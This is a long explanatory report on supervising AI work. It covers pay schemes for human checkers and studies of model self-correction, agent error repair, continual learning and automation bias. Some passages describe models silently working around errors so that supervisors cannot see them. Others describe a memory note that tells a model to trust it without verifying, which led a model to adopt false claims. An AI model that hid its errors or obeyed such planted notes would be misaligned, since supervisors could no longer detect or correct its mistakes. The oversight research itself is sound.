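Her effort increases smoothly from zero as her ability rises past 0.18, and the success rate does not return to 75% until her ability reaches about 0.47. Delegation changes abruptly because each task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so if delegating one task raises her payoff, she does best to delegate them all. For example, two workers may both be too poor at checking to bother with it. If one has an efficiency of 0.71, a task costs her 1.45 by hand, which is more than the 1.4 she loses by delegating, so she delegates everything and 65% of her tasks succeed. If the other has an efficiency of 0.73, a task costs her 1.35 by hand,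 so she does everything herself and 75% succeed.

Each of them knows how accurate the AI is and does what is best for herself, so the problem isn't laziness, overconfidence or too much trust. It arises because the worker loses much less from a failure than the employer does. A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 who can't check at all would choose to work by hand only if the difference between success and failure were worth more than 25 to her, which is nearly the employer's whole stake.

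For the same reason, better AI can produce worse results. With an efficiency of 0.8, a poor checker works by hand, because her loss from doing so is only 1. If the AI's accuracy then rises from 65% to 70%, her loss from delegating is 0.7, so she switches, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

The jump is sharp only when all tasks are alike. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the share of tasks delegated, the jump becomes a steep slope, and workers who check poorly go from delegating nothing to delegating everything as efficiency falls from 0.72 to 0.68. They also find that workers who overestimate the AI over-delegate more often, so this bias worsens over-delegation, though over-delegation can occur without it.

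There is little evidence yet that real workers behave this way. Huang and colleagues illustrate how the model could be fitted to data, using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 diagnoses in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with help. That resembles a worker giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

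### Paying someone to find rare errors

An employer could try to close the incentive gap by paying for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as machines improve, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a worker would accept a minimum payment of 1 for the effort of checking a job, and checking always finds any error. She receives a bonus whenever the final result is correct. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, she gets the bonus on 90% of jobs without checking. Checking raises her chance of getting it by only ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 10 to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, it has to be at least 100. She then checks every job and every result is correct, so the firm pays 100 per job for checking she would have done for 1.

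*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the result to checkers who sometimes miss errors. If p is the machine's error rate, the smallest bonus that sustains a given level of effort is

bonus = (cost of a little more effort) / (p × resulting increase in the chance of catching an error)

As p approaches zero, the bonus grows without limit. This holds for any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the final results.

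A firm may therefore prefer a less accurate machine. If each missed error costs the firm 5,000, a machine with a 1% error rate costs it an average of 50 per job when nobody checks, which is less than the bonus of 100 needed to get the worker to check. With a 10% error rate, a bonus of only 10 is enough to get the worker to catch every error, so the firm saves 40 per job by using the less accurate machine. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research for managers, lists using less accurate AI among the rational responses, along with delaying the adoption of better AI or relying on the AI alone and accepting its occasional failures.

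In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay her more to get her to make an effort. Colliard and Zhao conclude that AI can raise both the pay of finance workers and the demand for them. If firms keep their overseers and pay them by results, the overseers earn more as errors become rarer.

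The paradox depends on limits to how hard a firm can punish the checker. In principle, the firm could pay her 1 for each correct result and fine her 99 for each error that gets through. She would then check every job and earn only enough to make up for her effort. But few people would sign such a contract, and it could ruin a checker who sometimes misses errors through no fault of her own.

### Bounties, planted errors and liability

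The firm can pay checkers for each error they find instead of for correct results. At a 1% error rate, a bounty of 100 per error gives the checker the same reason to check as the bonus did, but it costs the firm only 1 per job on average because only one job in a hundred has an error. This only works if the firm can tell a real error from an invented one, which is easy when the invoice and the purchase order are on file and hard when the output is a strategy memo. The checker's income is also irregular, since there is more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors in 100 jobs.

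Planted errors make the checker's income steadier. If the firm adds ten faulty jobs to every hundred real ones, about 10% of all jobs contain an error, and a bounty of 10 is enough. The total cost is about 1.1 per real job. The firm also learns how good the checker is, because it knows which errors it planted. A checker who catches 30 of 40 planted errors probably catches about three-quarters of the real ones, provided planted and real errors look alike. So the firm has to know what sort of mistakes its machine makes, and the checker must not be able to tell which errors were planted.

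Some employers can observe checking directly, for example through records of which documents a worker opened. Huang and colleagues examine a reward for effort that offsets a fifth of the cost of that effort. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, this reward lowers the ability at which she starts to check from 0.18 to 0.14. But a worker can open an invoice without comparing the figures, so paying her for opening documents gives her a reason to open them whether or not she checks them.

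Incentives that are more targeted than a fixed payment also have drawbacks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that dynamic bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, so participants completed fewer tasks. The bonuses sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better.

Wharton also recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a machine's overall error rate is 1%, but all its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of jobs. It is wrong in one in five of those jobs, so even a bonus for correct results, the expensive kind of payment, needs to be only 5. The firm pays it only on those jobs, so the average cost is 0.25 per job instead of 100. This works only if someone knows where the weak spots are and the other 95% of jobs contain no errors.

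All these schemes assume that the firm wants errors caught. Where most of the damage falls on others, liability can give the firm a reason to catch them. Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, and compulsory insurance. They expect experts to find work where failure is already expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Suppliers of agents might then compete by guaranteeing results and paying for failures, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They expect this business to be concentrated in a few companies with enough capital to cover large losses.

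Liability encourages a firm to check machine work only if someone can trace the harm to the firm while it still exists. It also has little effect on firms with few assets, since a firm worth one million loses no more from causing ten million in damage than from causing one million. Compulsory insurance helps with the second problem, but it encourages checking only if the insurer can see how well the firm checks and sets the premium accordingly.

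Even full liability does not guarantee that a firm will check its machines' work, because the amount of checking depends heavily on how the firm pays its checkers. In the earlier example, the firm bore the full 5,000 in damage from each error and still preferred to leave the better machine unchecked, because errors cost it 50 per job and the bonus cost 100. The damage would have to exceed 10,000 per error before the firm paid the bonus. With the bounty, checking costs 1 per job, so the firm would pay for it once the damage exceeded 100 per error.

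### When the machine changes after the contract is set

These contracts all use an error rate measured before the work began. Suppose the firm set its bonus for correct results at 10 when the machine was wrong 10% of the time, and the machine then learns until it is wrong only 2% of the time. Checking now earns the worker 0.2 per job on average and costs her 1, so she stops. Errors then get through in 2% of jobs, up from none when she was checking, even though the machine makes far fewer mistakes.

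That assumes she notices the improvement. If she doesn't, she keeps checking and the results stay good. If she wrongly believes the machine has improved, she stops checking and 10% of the errors get through. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such mistaken beliefs affect workers' effort, and therefore whether a better machine improves joint results. People have many opportunities to make such mistakes when a machine keeps learning.

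Learning also changes the kinds of error the machine makes. Huang and colleagues treat checking ability as a fixed trait of the worker and say their model does not cover learning. In practice, ability depends partly on how well a worker knows the machine's faults. The worker with a checking ability of 1 succeeds at 80% of her tasks. Suppose learning raises the machine's accuracy from 65% to 70%, but its remaining errors are unfamiliar, and her ability to catch them drops to 0.3. If she doesn't realise this and keeps her effort at 0.68, success falls to about 77%. The firm's planted errors won't reveal the drop in her ability if they still imitate the old mistakes, because she will go on catching them and scoring well.

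Catalini and colleagues do include change over time. In their model, alignment, the degree to which machines do what people intended, settles at

T / (T + η × gap)

where T is the share of human time spent on steering and verification, gap is the measurability gap when it is positive, and η is how quickly machines drift when nobody checks them. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.4, spending a tenth of human time on oversight gives an alignment of 0.2, and spending half gives 0.56. The equation treats oversight as maintenance that never ends, which suits a learning machine. But the drift it describes depends on the gap alone, so a machine that learned nothing would drift as fast as one that learned every day.

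Catalini and colleagues also point out that experts' corrections become training data, so experts who check today's machine help to build one that needs them less. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". They expect experts to supply corrections anyway, because if one refuses, a competitor will sell similar ones.

A clerk who is the only person to know a firm's suppliers can more easily withhold what she knows about the causes of errors. Suppose the software misreads one supplier's form every month and she earns a bounty of 100 each time she catches the error. She earns 1,200 a year if she corrects only the payments, but just 100 in total if she reports the cause the first time and the software learns from it. A firm that wants the software to learn from its checkers therefore has to pay more for reporting a cause than for catching a single error.

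The firm also has to update its bounties and planted errors as the machine learns. One way is to let the machine learn only at scheduled updates and have people check a random sample of its work after each one. The firm can then reset the bounties and plant the kinds of errors the machine now makes. The machine stays fixed between updates, as the models assume, but it keeps repeating any mistake it has not yet learned to avoid.

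## Tests of how well AI systems correct themselves and learn from experience

How closely a firm needs to check an AI system's work depends on how many errors the system corrects before anyone sees them and whether it repeats those errors later. Researchers usually test these two abilities separately. To test self-correction, they start from an error and see whether the system fixes it. Tests of learning give the system a series of tasks and measure whether the earlier ones improve its work on the later ones.

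### Correcting an answer without outside help

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. When the models reviewed their answers without outside feedback, the answers often got no better and sometimes got worse. In July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu still treated this as an established result in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks.

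A model can lower its score by reviewing its answers, because it may change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 problems right. On review, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers but changes 6 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, so its score falls to 79. If it had reviewed only the wrong answers, it would have scored 85, but choosing those answers requires an answer key. Tests in which a model retries only its wrong answers therefore overstate how well it corrects itself.

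*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and repairing it. In the invoice office, comparing an invoice with its purchase order reveals most errors, and the software does the rest of the correction.

A system can be better at detecting its mistakes than at correcting them, or the reverse. Li tested three models, all now old, on 500 school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku got 148 of them wrong. When Li asked it whether those solutions were correct, it rejected only 15, but when Li told it to check and correct them, it repaired 43. It may have repaired many of them by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake. GPT-3.5 rejected 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but repaired only 45. Li counted only wrong solutions, so the detection figures favour models that readily reject solutions, and a model that rejected everything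 would score 100%.

Language models seem to have trouble locating errors. In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair a reasoning error once someone told them where it was, but could not find it themselves. Li's results partly support this. When GPT-3.5 and Claude relied on their own guesses about where the error was, they repaired only 26 and 19 solutions respectively, fewer than with no hint. DeepSeek's model did slightly better with its own guesses, repairing 8 of its 30 errors instead of the 5 it repaired with no hint.

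DeepSeek's model was the most accurate of the three and repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to repair than slips in arithmetic. Thirty errors are too few to establish this, and the models classified their own errors. But if Li is right, supervisors will spend longer on each error that reaches them as models improve.

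### Errors that appear to be someone else's

Models may fail to detect errors partly because of how the harness presents text to them. A chat model's input labels each passage with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether that label affects how a model treats an error.

Researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which the model did not correct it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or a note from the system's memory. They counted a run as a success only if the model named the claim and rejected it.

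With the audit instruction alone, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the planted error in 5 of 30 mathematics problems. When the same claim also appeared as a memory note, the model flagged the error in 21. Llama-3.3-70B's count rose from 0 to 26. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task that Chen, Su and colleagues tested, at least one label significantly raised the detection rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition does not explain the effect, because repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its count only from 5 to 7.

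However, the relabelling did not significantly change the final answers. With the audit instruction alone, Qwen reached the right answer in 23 of the 30 problems and Llama in 21, usually by recalculating without mentioning the error. With the memory label, Llama flagged 26 errors but got only 17 final answers right, a drop that could be chance in a sample this small. So relabelling helps someone who reads the model's working more than someone who uses only the answer. This is still useful to a supervisor because, as Bainbridge warned, a model that silently works around its mistakes hides them.

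All the models in the main experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and those trained to reason at length had less to gain from relabelling. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of the planted errors without it, and in a small additional check DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them. Developers now train some models specifically to correct themselves. Both developments suggest that the 2023 finding no longer holds equally for every model, though flagging a planted arithmetic error is easier than finding an unknown error in a long piece of work.

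### Repair with exact feedback

The best current models are very good at correcting errors when something else detects and locates them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models short writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count and a set of required words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, such as 12 extra words or a missing required word. The model could revise up to eight times and succeeded if any single draft met all the rules.

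Averaged over three kinds of rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4%, although it received the same complete and correct reports. Size explains only part of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times its size, succeeded in 56.0%. Better first drafts don't explain Llama's success rate, because when Llama and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, its rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than theirs.

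When models failed, they often resubmitted an earlier draft word for word. In single-revision tests, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged whether it was told to cut ten words or add twenty. Better feedback may therefore not help a weak model.

Few jobs provide feedback this good. A program can count words, but it can't list everything wrong with a strategy memo. The tasks also differ from the 2023 reasoning problems, so the two sets of results do not show exactly how much the feedback contributes. The results do suggest that the best models' remaining difficulty is mostly in detecting and locating errors.

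### How often agents repair errors during real tasks

An agent at work gets feedback somewhere between these extremes. It can see what its actions did, but no program lists its mistakes. In an October 2026 study, *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 records of agents working on desktop and web tasks and identified 1,403 errors. Two AI models proposed the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

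In one record, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA", the code for Seattle, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step and had the airline's page open again three steps later, without help and using only the evidence on the screen.

The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors in the desktop tasks, or 55%, and 66 of 201 in the web tasks, or 33%. These rates can't be used to compare the difficulty of desktop and web tasks, because the web agent used a different model and harness, and its records lacked screenshots, which gave the researchers less evidence of repairs. It is more informative to compare models on the same desktop tasks. On those where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. None of the models in the study is among the strongest today, so current agents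 may do better.

Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, counting from the error. A few took far longer, up to 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the researchers saw no sign that the agent had recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

Repairing only some of the errors in a task did little good.

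| Errors the agent repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| All | 60.0% |

Easy tasks probably account for part of this pattern, since agents are more likely both to repair their errors and to finish the job when a task is easy. Even when agents repaired every error the researchers found, they failed two tasks in five. A supervisor who sees that an agent has corrected its errors therefore still has to check the result.

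Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. Depending on the model, the program identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would leave unrepaired, so a supervisor who relied only on its predictions would miss the rest. The program needs something else to detect the error first, and the researchers did not test whether intervening based on its predictions improves the work.

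The study offers weak evidence that agents learn within a single task. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think the first repair helped with later ones, but an agent that repairs one error of a given type can probably repair others of that type anyway. To separate the two explanations, they would have to compare how often agents repair the same later errors with and without the earlier repair.

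### Five connected jobs

The *Continual Learning Exam* is meant to test whether agents with frozen weights carry lessons from one assignment to the next. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same job. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the company has missed. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design and prepares the patched design for security approval. Finally, it writes a notice for customers who have bought affected chips.

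An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and the levels it never reaches count as failures. In one full run, agents had one attempt at each level. In a second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it completed all five levels in 28 tasks (23.3%). Across 17 systems, the median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

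When each level counts only the tasks that reached it, the published pass rates do not support reading the 23.3% as evidence that the agent gets worse as a job goes on.

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

After the first level, the share does not fall steadily, even though later levels have more requirements. The agent may have learned from the earlier assignments, or the tasks that reached level 5 may be the ones in fields where Opus 5 was strong from the start. These results cannot show which, so the score mixes learning with prior ability.

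The gain between the two runs does not measure learning alone either. An agent that revises the same assignment after feedback is correcting itself, and it may also succeed because it had another try. If it had a 40% chance of passing on each of two independent attempts, it would pass at least once 64% of the time without learning anything. The runs also vary by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness scored 11.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with two.

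To measure what an agent gains from earlier tasks, researchers would run the same model twice, once with its stored knowledge intact and once with the harness reset before every task. The benchmark's team describes this comparison as a separate experiment. Measuring learning within a task would require another experiment, with the harness reset before every level. After those resets, the agent would still have the files it made earlier, which can help it even without stored lessons.

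With feedback and revision, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in the OpenClaw harness. Since the weights were identical, the difference must come from the harness, though harnesses differ in their tools and control code as well as in what they store in memory.

Grading errors may lower all of these scores somewhat. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of requirements, but a level has 27 requirements on average and an agent must meet them all. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of requirements at random, it would fail about one perfect submission in four.

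### When one lesson overwrites another

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and Google DeepMind came closer to isolating what an agent learns and forgets. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's accuracy before training, then trained it on one group of 50 tasks after another. After each group, they retested it on separate tasks from every group. The agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights, so only the harness could change. After each training task, the agent found out whether it had succeeded.

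One pair of groups used the same tools and similar requests. In the first group, the user left out a detail the agent needed, so the agent had to ask for it. In the second, the user supplied everything, and needless questions counted against the agent.

Before training, the agent succeeded in 53.8% of the tasks with missing details. It usually guessed the details, and asked the user in only about 5% of attempts. A method called GEPA then rewrote the strategy section of the agent's instructions. After the first block of tasks, the agent asked in 29.8% of attempts, and its accuracy on the tasks with missing details was 15.5 percentage points higher than before training. After the second block, of 50 tasks, it asked in only 11.2% of attempts, and the gain in accuracy had shrunk to 2.5 points.

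A single rule would have worked for both groups of tasks: ask if a required detail is missing, and otherwise go ahead. But GEPA had turned a lesson about some requests into a rule for all of them. During the second block, the agent saw only tasks in which asking was a mistake, and the requests looked much like the earlier ones, so GEPA replaced that rule with the opposite one, which favoured immediate action.

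Keeping lessons as separate notes reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it. ReasoningBank stores a note after each task, without changing the instructions, and retrieves the note from the most similar past request. On the tasks with missing details, its gain fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. By the end, 52% of these tasks retrieved a note from the other group. Requests from different groups were about as similar as requests within one group, so a stricter similarity threshold could not have separated the two groups.

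Learning from one kind of task can also make an agent worse at another kind that it has not yet trained on. In a longer sequence, GEPA first trained the agent on database questions and added instructions to explore the database and verify results. Accuracy on the tasks with missing details, which the agent had not yet trained on, then fell 6.8 points below its starting level. The instructions led the agent to look for the missing details with its tools instead of asking the user.

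The table gives averages over four sequences, in percentage points. The third method, Meta-Harness, uses a coding agent to edit the instructions, the stored files and the control code.

| Method | Gain right after training on a group | Loss linked to training on other groups | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

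The columns don't add up because the losses include harm done before a group's own training began, and the gains at the end include later improvements. With all three methods, the agent finished better on average than it started. But GEPA, which improved the agent most on the current job, also reduced its performance most on the others.

A system can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. When GEPA moved from science experiments to customer requests and then to databases, it added new sections to the instructions and kept the old ones word for word, and accuracy on the science tasks continued to rise. In another sequence, though, it condensed seven sections of database advice into one, and the agent lost its entire four-point gain on one of the databases. When tasks from four groups arrived in random order instead of in blocks, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9.

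### Learning from ordinary feedback

In July, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company and tested its memory system, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their agent answered bank customers, played by another AI model, and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. The comparison agent could search the same documents but stored nothing between attempts.

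The agent learned from two kinds of feedback that many firms already have. One was a verdict on whether it had handled the case correctly. The other added the correct sequence of actions after a failure, much as an agent might see how a colleague resolved the case. After each case, the agent wrote a short rule for what to do in a given situation. If it failed and received only the verdict, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right action.

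Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent with verdicts alone, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. The corrections helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved in four attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better with the other's notes than with none, Mistral by 22 points and Claude by 7. A firm may therefore be able to change models without losing everything its agent has learned.

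Some of these gains may be recall, because each of the 97 tasks came up four times and the agent received the solution to a task after failing it. If Claude had succeeded at its usual rate on the first attempt and then applied every solution perfectly, its average would have been about 81%. It reached 39.7%, so it often failed to find or apply the right solution even when the answers were available. The feedback was also free of mistakes, which is rare in a real office.

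This study doesn't contradict the results on forgetting. Tablan and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when the same cases come back under the same policies, while Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether it keeps a lesson when the work changes. An invoice office needs the first ability for the bills that the same suppliers send every month, and the second for when a supplier changes its form or the firm changes its rules.

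The form of the notes may also have helped at the bank, because a rule that names the situation it applies to is less likely to affect other work than a general instruction to act quickly. The system also had a procedure for merging rules when nearly identical situations called for different actions. This procedure might have preserved the lesson about asking for missing details, but Tablan and colleagues tested it only on banking cases.

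### What a supervisor can rely on

An agent is more likely to repair an error when something in its surroundings reveals it, such as a failed test, a page that doesn't open, or a payment that doesn't match the purchase order. If nothing irreversible is at stake, a supervisor can often give the agent a few steps before she intervenes. In the desktop tasks, agents that recognised and repaired an error finished the repair within two more steps 73% of the time. That figure excludes errors they never repaired, so she should step in if the error is still there after a few steps. She has much less reason to expect a repair if nothing in the agent's surroundings contradicts the error. For example, when an outdated purchase order matches a wrong payment, asking the agent to look again may produce the same wrong payment with more confidence.

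She should be more careful with what the agent stores. In another test by Chen, Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from a memory note in only 1 of 30 problems. It adopted the false claim in 21 when the researchers added a sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Instructing an agent to trust its notes, as a harness might, can therefore lead it to repeat an error from one bad lesson. The banking agent had the opposite instruction, which was to follow the policy documents if a note conflicted with them.

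Testing each change before the agent adopts it also helps. Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current kind of task. On the two groups that differed in whether the agent should ask, the average loss was 0.5 points with this check and 5.5 points when Chen, Huang and colleagues removed it. But because the check covered only the current tasks, Meta-Harness accepted an edit in the longer sequence that replaced the rule about asking for missing details, and the share of attempts in which the agent asked fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

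A supervisor can catch such losses by rerunning a set of old jobs after every update and comparing each result with the agent's best earlier score on that kind of job. At the end of GEPA's training, the agent scored 2.5 and 6.5 points higher on the two groups than at the start, but on one of them it had fallen 13 points from its best earlier score. A supervisor who compared only the start and end scores would miss that loss.

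## Experiments on how well people check machine work

A worker may skip a check because it is not worth her effort, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. But experiments show that people also miss errors they are trying to catch. Sometimes their attention declines. Sometimes they show automation bias, accepting a machine's output even though other available information contradicts it. They may also consider all the information in front of them but misjudge how far to trust themselves or the machine. These failures need different remedies, because a clerk who has stopped looking at invoices has a different problem from one who studies them closely but overrules the software when it is right.

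### Falling attention

In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, once a second. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's warning that people can watch an uneventful display for only about half an hour comes from research of this kind.

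Mackworth's servicemen had only one thing to watch, but most supervisors have other work. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh put volunteers in a simulated cockpit, where they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteers had to notice. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the system monitored it well even when its reliability was constant.

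The volunteers could see the failures, but they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. Psychologists call this complacency. It is partly sensible, since a person with three tasks should spend less time on the one that usually runs without help, but the volunteers checked that task too little.

If people watch a machine less when it is reliable, a better machine might lead to worse results. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications only on whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

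He randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or flawless recommendations, and told them how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without it. The table gives his estimates for those 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters and excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help | Recommendations that were right | Recruiters' correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
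|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Flawless | 100% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI paid less attention and did worse than those with the weaker one. His results support this only weakly. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the other score, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, but its statistical significance is still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

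The times also do not fit the title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. The group with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already read. It may be more accurate to say that a visibly unreliable machine made people more attentive.

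In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) criticizes the experiment because the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others read that theirs performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected them more than the ten-point difference in accuracy. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the result on time and effort, but not the result on accuracy.

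He also points out that a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who stayed attentive. That is a good argument for automating this task, where a test score determines the right answer in every case. An employer filling a real job rarely has such a score and has to find another way to judge whether the AI can be left unchecked.

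### Automation bias

Experiments can isolate automation bias only if they give people evidence that shows whether the machine's recommendation is right. Without that evidence, a recruiter may accept a wrong recommendation because nothing in the application contradicts it, which is not necessarily automation bias.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people check machine work, using students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and the experimenters told them so. Some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

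The students may have made the first type of error because their attention fell and they stopped reading the gauges and waited for a prompt. The second type, following advice that the gauges contradicted, fits the definition of automation bias better, although some of those students may not have looked at the gauges either. In both cases the students did worse with a fairly good aid than they would have without it.

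Professional experience does not prevent the problem. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automatic instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would never shut down an engine because of such a warning, and would only reduce its power to idle. Employers therefore may not be able to rely on what staff say about whether they check the software's work.

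### Misjudging oneself and the machine

People can also rely too little on a machine. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. Most of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

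The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their assessments and the AI's by about 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing their average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted that a condition was almost certainly absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did worse with it when they would have been confident without it that the condition was absent.

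The radiologists spent about 4% longer on a case when they had the AI's predictions, so falling attention can't explain the losses. Agarwal and colleagues trace them to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although much of it came from the X-ray they had just read.

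The second mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a condition is as likely as not, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to three to one in favour. If the radiologist and the AI both see the shadow and have nothing else to go on, the right answer is still three to one, or 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's three to one as a separate finding multiplies the two and gets nine to one, or 90%. This mistake can leave him further from the truth than he was before he saw the AI's prediction. Giving the AI too little weight can't do that by itself, because he still gains from the prediction by moving in the right direction, though not far enough.

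People who give too little weight to the AI may distrust it or trust themselves too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that could distinguish these explanations. In its first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that statements rated 80% likely to be true were true about 80% of the time.

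People with this help were right 73.5% of the time. If they had always agreed with the AI, they would have been right 73.3% of the time. The totals are close because people did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was very high.

In the second stage, new participants each judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. Their answers without it showed how informative their own knowledge and searching were, so the researchers could measure whether people who saw the estimate gave the right weight to each source. Participants reacted to the AI about as strongly as they should have, but they overreacted to their own evidence.

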